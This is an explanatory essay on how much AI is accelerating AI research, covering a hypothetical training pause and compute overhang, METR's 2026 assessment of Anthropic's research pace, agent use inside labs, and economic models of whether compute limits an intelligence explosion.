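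The argument depends on the supply of chips growing whether or not AI improves. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' blog stated this assumption explicitly, writing that compute will keep getting cheaper "regardless of whether we pause frontier AI". This is plausible for the price of computation, which was falling long before ChatGPT, but much less plausible for the number of chips, because companies buy AI chips to run models that people pay for.

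The years since Altman's argument are good evidence that AI progress increases spending on chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, after ChatGPT had attracted users and investors. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's AI compute grew about 36-fold in three years. Gains in compute per dollar explain a factor of only 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 16 for extra spending. Some of that spending would have happened anyway, for recommender systems and other uses, but probably not most of it. Building AI quickly used up much of the slack that existed in 2023, as Altman's argument implies, but it also led companies to build far more hardware than they otherwise would have. A year after making the argument, Altman tried to raise $7 trillion, which would have added much more hardware.

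Suppose governments impose a one-year pause at the end of 2026, banning any training run larger than those already completed but letting companies keep running existing models. How much larger training runs could be after the pause depends heavily on chip production. In the table, the world's AI compute at the start of the pause is set to 1. The last column shows how much larger the largest training run could be on the day the ban ends, assuming it always uses the same share of the world's chips.

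| During 2027 | World compute at end of 2027 | Compared with no pause | Jump when the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2.5 | — | None, because runs grow through the year |
| Pause, chip sales keep growing | 2.5 | The same | 2.5-fold |
| Pause, chip sales stay flat | 1.8 | 28% less | 1.8-fold |
| Pause, chip sales fall by half | 1.4 | 44% less | 1.4-fold |
| Pause, chip production stops | 1.0 | 60% less | None |

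If chip production continues at full speed, the pause creates the overhang its opponents predict. But developers end 2027 with the same chips they would have had without a pause, and with older models. They then catch up on a year of growth in training compute in one step, and people never see the models that would have come in between. If chip production stops, training compute doesn't jump, and the world's compute stays at least a year behind its previous path.

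A ban like this would probably fall between those two cases. Existing models would still earn money, and demand for them already strains the supply of chips, so chips would still have buyers. Chipmakers and power companies also have long projects under way that they would be reluctant to abandon in the first year. But some investors are paying for future models rather than current ones.

The table leaves out software improvements, which would add to the jump if researchers could keep working on better methods during the ban. If methods became three times as efficient in a year and chip production continued, the first training run after the pause could use 7.5 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Stopping chip production might not slow research on methods much. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute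 and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

Developers might not be able to use all the extra compute immediately. The same commenter pointed out that companies need time to learn how to run much larger training runs, and the runs themselves take months. Governments could also lift the ban gradually. If they let the largest permitted run grow by 26% every three months, the usual pace of growth in compute, the size of training runs would not jump suddenly. Developers would still have many chips free to run copies of the models they trained.

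## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Compute limits how many ideas researchers can test, but AI increasingly affects how fast they can turn an idea into an experiment and interpret the result. The best public estimate of that effect comes from the evaluation group METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most useful.

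### Activity, labour uplift and pace

Activity is the easiest thing to count. It includes lines of code, experiments and the hours that AI agents spend running, all of which can grow much faster than useful research. Suppose a researcher spends half the day writing code and the other half deciding what to test and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times faster and doesn't help with the rest, then

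labour uplift = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

Even instant coding would only double the overall speed of a researcher who spends half their time coding. If AI makes coding eight times faster and the researcher still spends half of each day on it, they produce eight times as much code, but much of the extra code will do things that weren't worth the trouble before.

Labour uplift is more informative. It is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. Nobody can observe it directly, because that would require a comparison with a workplace without AI, which no longer exists. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a tenfold uplift as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to divide up the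 work and keep one another informed.

The pace multiplier compares the current speed of overall AI progress with its speed in an earlier period. It measures the outcome people care about, but it also captures everything else that changed between the two periods, such as larger budgets, new staff and new training methods. A slow baseline period inflates the multiplier. The multiplier also lags behind events because, as METR (2026) noted in July, progress becomes visible only once a model has the new capabilities. The pace measured in autumn 2026 therefore partly reflects research done months earlier with weaker AI.

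### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also showed the team its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. The team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

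The main public evidence is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The table compares the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
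| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The bottom of the range, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. METR gave two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

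The overall judgement also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with this judgement. It covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers, and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, that would mean it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI's share was probably smaller at first, since METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

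METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up so far therefore comes mostly from people working with AI.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's finding rules out the view that faster researchers achieve little without faster growth in compute, but that compute could still become a serious limit somewhat later.

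### How the index works

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, much as an exam board might compare students who sat different papers. In a standard version of the method,

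expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s describes how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

The method becomes less precise when models do very well. With s set to 1, a model whose ability matches the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and a one-point rise in ability takes it to 73%. If the model starts four points above the benchmark's difficulty, the same rise takes it from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way. By August, so were the company's best task-based tests of automated research, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026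 Risk Report* (2026). METR has the same difficulty with public models. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds "and are getting harder to measure".

Outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's scores because most of the several hundred benchmarks in its version of the index are internal. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The set of tests also changes. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that all the values on the new graph had shifted slightly.

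The estimated pace of progress also depends on which models are included. Adding unreleased models raised it from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published alongside a recent model, to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

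### Other explanations for the faster pace

Because training a model with more compute can raise its score, METR examined Anthropic's training compute. It is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration. Steady growth would have contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, so it can't explain the difference between the two periods.

A single large jump is harder to rule out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raises that figure to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace was around 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. If so, the pace has risen, but not for long enough to produce two years' progress in one.

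Another possibility is that Anthropic adopted a better training method later than its main competitor. Epoch AI found that the industry's best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On LessWrong, nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models produced almost all of that acceleration. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they weren't good enough at the time.

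That argument seriously challenges METR's figure of 80%. It explains the size and suddenness of the change, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI played a part in late 2025. But if the cause was a better training method, the pace should have risen only once, and scores should follow a new straight line after that. If the cause was help from AI, the line should bend upwards, because that help should keep growing as the models improve. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell a straight line from a slight curve, although METR saw internal evidence that may have been more decisive.

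Hiring probably contributed too. By dprkay's count, METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, and two of them mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, revealing only that it wasn't AI.

METR's finding about training compute also doesn't cover the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If Anthropic did this, and if the extra compute counts as a separate cause, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

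Anthropic's spending doesn't obviously support this. The company's total compute spending has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2023, with no clear change in that growth rate in late 2025. Its researchers could have received a larger share of the total, but the surge in customers during 2026 probably made that harder. The disagreement is also partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI allowed its staff to design and analyse them, then both the AI and the compute were necessary, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The distinction still matters for regulation because, as Tadepalli notes, limits on research compute are more attractive if that compute plays a large role.

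### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and used it on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also didn't publish separate figures for each stage of model training.

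Readers can redraw the trend lines from the index scores and dispute them, as dprkay did. Because of Anthropic's redactions, they can't check the finding about bottlenecks or METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle these questions, though. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what it showed.

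METR's estimate rests on its judgement, so its independence from Anthropic matters. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that the estimate is too high or too low, but readers have to take more on trust than they would with a published experiment.

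### Anthropic's threshold of two

METR could compare some of Anthropic's public statements with private ones. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. In it, Anthropic estimated a speedup of just under two times and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

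The confidence interval on METR's own index estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can measure the difference between 1.97 and 2. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and it is plausible that the increase comes from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

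METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

By early November, Anthropic had changed its public position, saying in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before AI had doubled the company's pace.

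### What AI agents do inside the labs

Researchers' daily work has changed a great deal, as we would expect if AI caused most of the acceleration. OpenAI reports that before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work.

That figure measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day and notes that the total includes agents working in parallel and any agents they launch. An hour an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as an hour spent finding a serious bug. Use is also very uneven. The median user among OpenAI's researchers consumed more than $600 of AI services a day at customer prices, while the top tenth each consumed more than $7,000. The average across the organisation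 is therefore a poor guide to a typical researcher's use, especially since OpenAI also counts managers and infrastructure staff as researchers.

OpenAI's count of experiments is a closer measure of research output. In August, the number per active experimenter reached its highest level since records began in January 2025, having risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly over the same period. Researchers would probably have run more experiments with the extra compute even without agents. The count could also have risen because researchers switched to smaller experiments.

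Success on individual tasks gives a better idea of how much work agents save people. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. Some interventions may have lasted only a minute, but the researcher still had to notice the problem, and the figure leaves out time lost on tasks where the agent failed.

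Some of the clearest gains from AI are in fixing technical problems. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Fewer also attend the sessions where specialists help colleagues with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Help from AI can save more time than it seems to, because a researcher who gets stuck in the evening no longer has to wait until the next day for an expert.

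Agents contribute much less to deciding what to research. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text they produce, and OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company believes it has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Until then, it expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck, as in the example of the researcher who spends only half the day on code.

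Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. The company says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes a large majority of the code that goes into its products.

Thomas Kwa examined the eightfold figure in a July note for METR (2026), though others at METR disagree with his conclusions. Code written by AI may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing, which alone would reduce the eightfold figure to fourfold. AI may also have made people more than 20 times faster at writing low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Some researchers may also be producing code that doesn't help their research,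 just because they enjoy working with agents.

A reader of the note pointed out that if coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half hadn't become any faster, useful code could at most double. The eightfold figure therefore implies that either AI has also sped up other parts of the job, or much of the extra code has little value. Both are probably true to some extent. In the OpenAI data, agents help with technical support and monitoring training runs as well as with code.

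Anthropic said in spring 2026 that research as a whole was going "well short of" twice as fast. Kwa thought this was compatible with a labour uplift of a factor of more than two, because research also depends on compute. By the same reasoning, the doubled pace that METR found implies a labour uplift well above two.

### How much faster researchers think they are

A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 is the best-known reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had shortened their work by about 20%.

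METR later tried an AI agent on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review (METR, 2025). This helps explain how AI could feel helpful and still slow developers down, because a developer may need longer to repair nearly finished code than to write it from scratch.

The trial is now mainly outdated as a measure of AI's usefulness, because agents have improved enormously since then. It has also become hard to repeat. When METR (2026) gathered newer data, many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most tended to drop out of the comparison. METR still thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had in early 2025.

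Anthropic's surveys have relied on its employees' own impressions. According to wunan, a LessWrong writer, an earlier survey of heavy users found a median uplift of two and a mean above three. The gap shows that a few people gave very high answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the survey cited in the report was little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it presented them. The public could see only a summary of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument also relied substantially on other internal evidence.

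In April 2026, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that, taken literally, a fourfold labour uplift would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for its technical staff working four times as fast, including in meetings, reading and thinking. Greenblatt considered this very unlikely. With low confidence, Greenblatt's best guess was an uplift of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone.

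People can easily report a larger speedup without being dishonest. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would once have taken two hours. AI made that task twelve times faster, but the researcher might never have made the chart without it. Someone who remembers a dozen such tasks will report a very large gain, even if choosing the next experiment takes as long as it did before.

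METR's assessment suggests that the sceptics were too cautious as well. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026, well below METR's estimate of about twofold. An uplift of 1.55 could still have been right for April, since newer models came out later, but it would be hard to reconcile with METR's main estimate for the autumn unless AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR believes.

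Anthropic's staff now estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12x, according to informal reports that Cotra cites. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had cut their time to 80% of normal when it had increased it to 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff are overestimating by the same factor, their actual uplift is about 8x. But their error could be much larger, because the developers in the trial were judging tasks that lasted a few hours at most, while Anthropic's researchers have to imagine months of work without the agents they use all day.

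## How research labour and compute combine

Faster coding helps a research team less if the team also has to wait for its experiments to run. If a team spends five days writing the code for an experiment and then five days waiting for the cluster to run it, coding ten times faster lets the team complete only about 1.8 times as many experiments in the same time.

A real team would probably do better by changing how it works. Researchers with time to spare could try an idea on a small model first, look for bugs before using the cluster, or watch a run closely and stop it once it was clearly failing. All of these use more labour to save compute. How much AI could speed up research without many more chips depends largely on how much compute such methods can save.

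### A formula with two inputs

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)^(1/p)

Y is research output, meaning the speed of software progress. L is research labour, whether done by people or AI systems, and K is experiment compute. All three equal 1 today, so an L of 10 means ten times as much labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters at today's levels. If a is 0.5, increasing labour by 1% raises output by about 0.5%, and so does increasing compute by 1%.

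The last symbol, p, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Its highest possible value is 1, which would make labour and compute fully interchangeable. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − p). With an elasticity of 0.5, a company minimising its costs would use only about 5% more compute per worker if compute became 10% cheaper relative to wages. When p is 0, the elasticity is 1 and the formula simplifies to Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).

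When p is negative, output has a ceiling. As L grows, L^p shrinks towards zero, and output approaches K × (1 − a)^(1/p). The table sets a to 0.5 and holds compute at today's level.

| p | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
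| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The waiting team corresponds to the last row, because its coding time and cluster time add up. Multiplying labour by ten gives fairly similar results in every row, even though the ceilings range from 2 to infinity. A lab could therefore increase its labour tenfold and still have little idea how close it was to the ceiling.

The ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If labour and compute both grow tenfold, output grows tenfold for any value of p, and a ceiling of 32 becomes 320. The table therefore describes a sudden jump in labour better than it describes the years to 2030, when new chips will keep adding compute.

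The results also depend heavily on a, which the table assumes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to estimate it from budgets. A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to what a little more of it would contribute, so labour's share of research spending should roughly equal a. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If a is one third, tenfold labour raises output only 2.2-fold at p = 0 and 1.9-fold at p = −0.2, where the ceiling drops from 32 to 7.6. If a is two thirds, that ceiling is 243, so no single ceiling is very reliable while a is this uncertain.

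How a lab divides its chips between AI labour and experiments also gives a clue to what each is worth. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share presumably started very small, but the increase suggests that OpenAI expected more from additional AI labour than from running more experiments on the same chips.

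### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have bought much more compute per worker.

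The basic version of their model is a straight line on logarithmic scales:

ln(compute ÷ workers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The slope, σ, is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which means that when the relative price of compute halved, companies used about six times as much of it per worker. This elasticity corresponds to a p of about 0.6. If a is 0.5, tenfold labour would then raise output 4.6-fold, and output would have no ceiling as labour increased further.

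The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

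Companies' budgets explain why the two answers are opposite. Over the decade, compute took a growing share of spending relative to labour. In the first version, compute was getting cheaper, so its growing share makes sense only if it could take over work that labour used to do. In the second, compute was getting more expensive, so its growing share suggests that companies couldn't manage without it. Errors in the data alone don't explain the disagreement, because the 95% range that allows for them is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and reaches only about 0.7 for the second.

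Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and they list several weaknesses in the data. Their headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers. They had financial statements with staff costs for only some companies and years, and filled in the rest from sources such as job postings and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each company was using. The model assumes all workers are equally good. Companies' hiring and purchases may affect wages and prices as well as respond to them.

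Whitfill and Wu's roughest assumption is that research compute equals a third of training compute for every company in every year. They based this on one report of how OpenAI split its compute between research and training in 2024. The assumption weakens the second estimate more, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The method relies on changes in experiments per worker, so all the variation then comes from headcount. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

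The true ratio may be very different. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed the same from year to year, but nobody has shown that it did.

The same group calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive and proposes better measurements. Labs could randomly give some teams more labour or more compute and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. Using AI labour in the experiment would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

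The survey would probably provide little evidence about ceilings, because managers can't judge progress finely enough to distinguish between values of p. With a at 0.5, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.41 if p is 0, by 1.40 if it is −0.2 and by 1.33 if it is −1. An experiment with AI agents would be much more informative, because a lab can increase their number a hundredfold for a week, which it can't do with people.

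### The case that compute will not bind early

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that p is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Sceptics usually take their values from other industries, where estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI, for example, cited an elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a p of about −0.4. If that value held for AI research, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now unless compute also increased.

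Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to how labour and compute combine in AI research. AI researchers often learn a lot from tiny models, whereas a manufacturer can't learn much by making a tiny washing machine. Researchers can also choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and make every stage of the software more efficient. If labour were abundant, they could do far more of this.

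The industrial estimates also come from studies in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an influx of AI researchers could change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of these studies cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find new ways to use whichever input has become plentiful, and p moves closer to 0. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

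Another difference is that factories in these studies hired more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, researchers with better judgement can achieve a lot more with the same chips.

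Davidson also questions whether the supply of experiments is fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count and that these need more compute as models grow. Davidson answers that for ten years training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, but algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

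That answer is less decisive than it looks, because the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. Steady progress while the workforce more than doubles each year could mean that something else is holding progress back, or that good ideas are getting harder to find.

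Davidson's narrow range for p depends mainly on a judgement about the ceiling. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Someone who expects compute to be a severe bottleneck would reject that judgement. Forethought labels the essay a rough research note, and Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

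The measured speed-up at Anthropic makes the most pessimistic row of the table hard to believe. With p at −1 and a at 0.5, doubling the pace of research would take unlimited labour unless experiment compute also grew. But Davidson's range for p, from −0.2 to 0, does not guarantee very fast research, because ten times the labour raises output only about threefold.

### Whether today's balance is special

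Ryan Greenblatt objected that calculations like these assume labour and compute are equally scarce today. If a company had all of today's compute but only one slow researcher, Bob, he could set L and K to 1, apply the formula with a strongly negative p and conclude that even billions of brilliant researchers would make progress only a few times faster. Real companies already progress far faster than Bob could. His calculation gives such a low ceiling because it ignores how much scarcer his labour is than the company's compute.

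The formula errs in the opposite direction if the company has today's researchers but almost no compute. So anyone who uses a = 0.5 for 2026 needs a reason to think labour and compute are about equally scarce now. Greenblatt thought this would be a strange coincidence, because the compute available for experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour had grown by only three or four.

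A strongly negative p is hard to reconcile with what companies spend on compute. Suppose labour and compute mattered equally in 2012 and p was −0.4. If labour then grew a thousandfold and compute a hundred-millionfold, by 2025 compute would be so plentiful that 1% more of it would raise output by only 0.01%. Companies would have little reason to buy more for experiments, yet they are spending billions on it.

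Davidson accepted that this was a strong objection to the simple formula, but defended the assumption about the present. Companies offer top researchers enormous salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither labour nor compute is close to worthless today. The objection is also weaker if K stands for near-frontier experiments, because their number has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

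This defence does not apply to Greenblatt's other thought experiment, in which OpenAI has the same computers but its staff think ten times more slowly and none are better than its median technical employee today. Greenblatt guesses that progress would be perhaps ten times slower. If so, it would be odd if making the real staff ten times faster, and all as good as the best of them, achieved almost nothing. Someone who believes in a low ceiling has to argue either that the slow company would do nearly as well as the real one, or that the benefits of better researchers happen to run out at about the level of OpenAI's current staff.

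The second option has some basis, because companies hire until another researcher is no longer worth the cost, which should put them somewhere near the point where labour and compute are both scarce. But that only explains why returns are balanced today, not why they would collapse soon afterwards.

### Algorithms that need scale

The opposing case is based on what researchers have discovered so far. If the most valuable ideas help only in very large training runs, faster researchers on a fixed cluster would mostly find small improvements.

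Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, they changed the components of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes gave less than a twofold improvement. Together, the components they tested made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a design common before 2017. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

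Scale explained much of the difference. The team trained LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance and about 1/29 to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2017 lowered the fraction to about 1/77, so the same idea was worth far more to a company with a large cluster.

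A second change was in how to divide a training budget between model size and data. The 2020 Kaplan scaling rule put most extra compute into larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increased the model and its training data in equal proportion, which makes little difference in small runs and much more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule together accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

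Sanderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) by sorting innovations into those that depend on large amounts of compute and those that don't. The second group gave gains of up to 3.5-fold even with limited hardware. But the most important advances depended on compute, and many of them concerned attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to relate different parts of a text.

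These findings are a good reason to expect slower progress on a fixed cluster than the historical rate suggests. They are weaker evidence that researchers need enormous experiments to make discoveries. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient in tiny models, so a small experiment could reveal its value. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of no more than 29 million parameters and still found that its advantage grows with scale. They extrapolated their figures for larger models from these results.

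Small experiments can reveal gains that hold at large scale, but even careful ones can mislead a whole field until somebody checks the result at a larger scale. Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan scaling rule partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. Developers who followed the rule lost a factor of about 3.7 in compute efficiency at 2023 compute levels.

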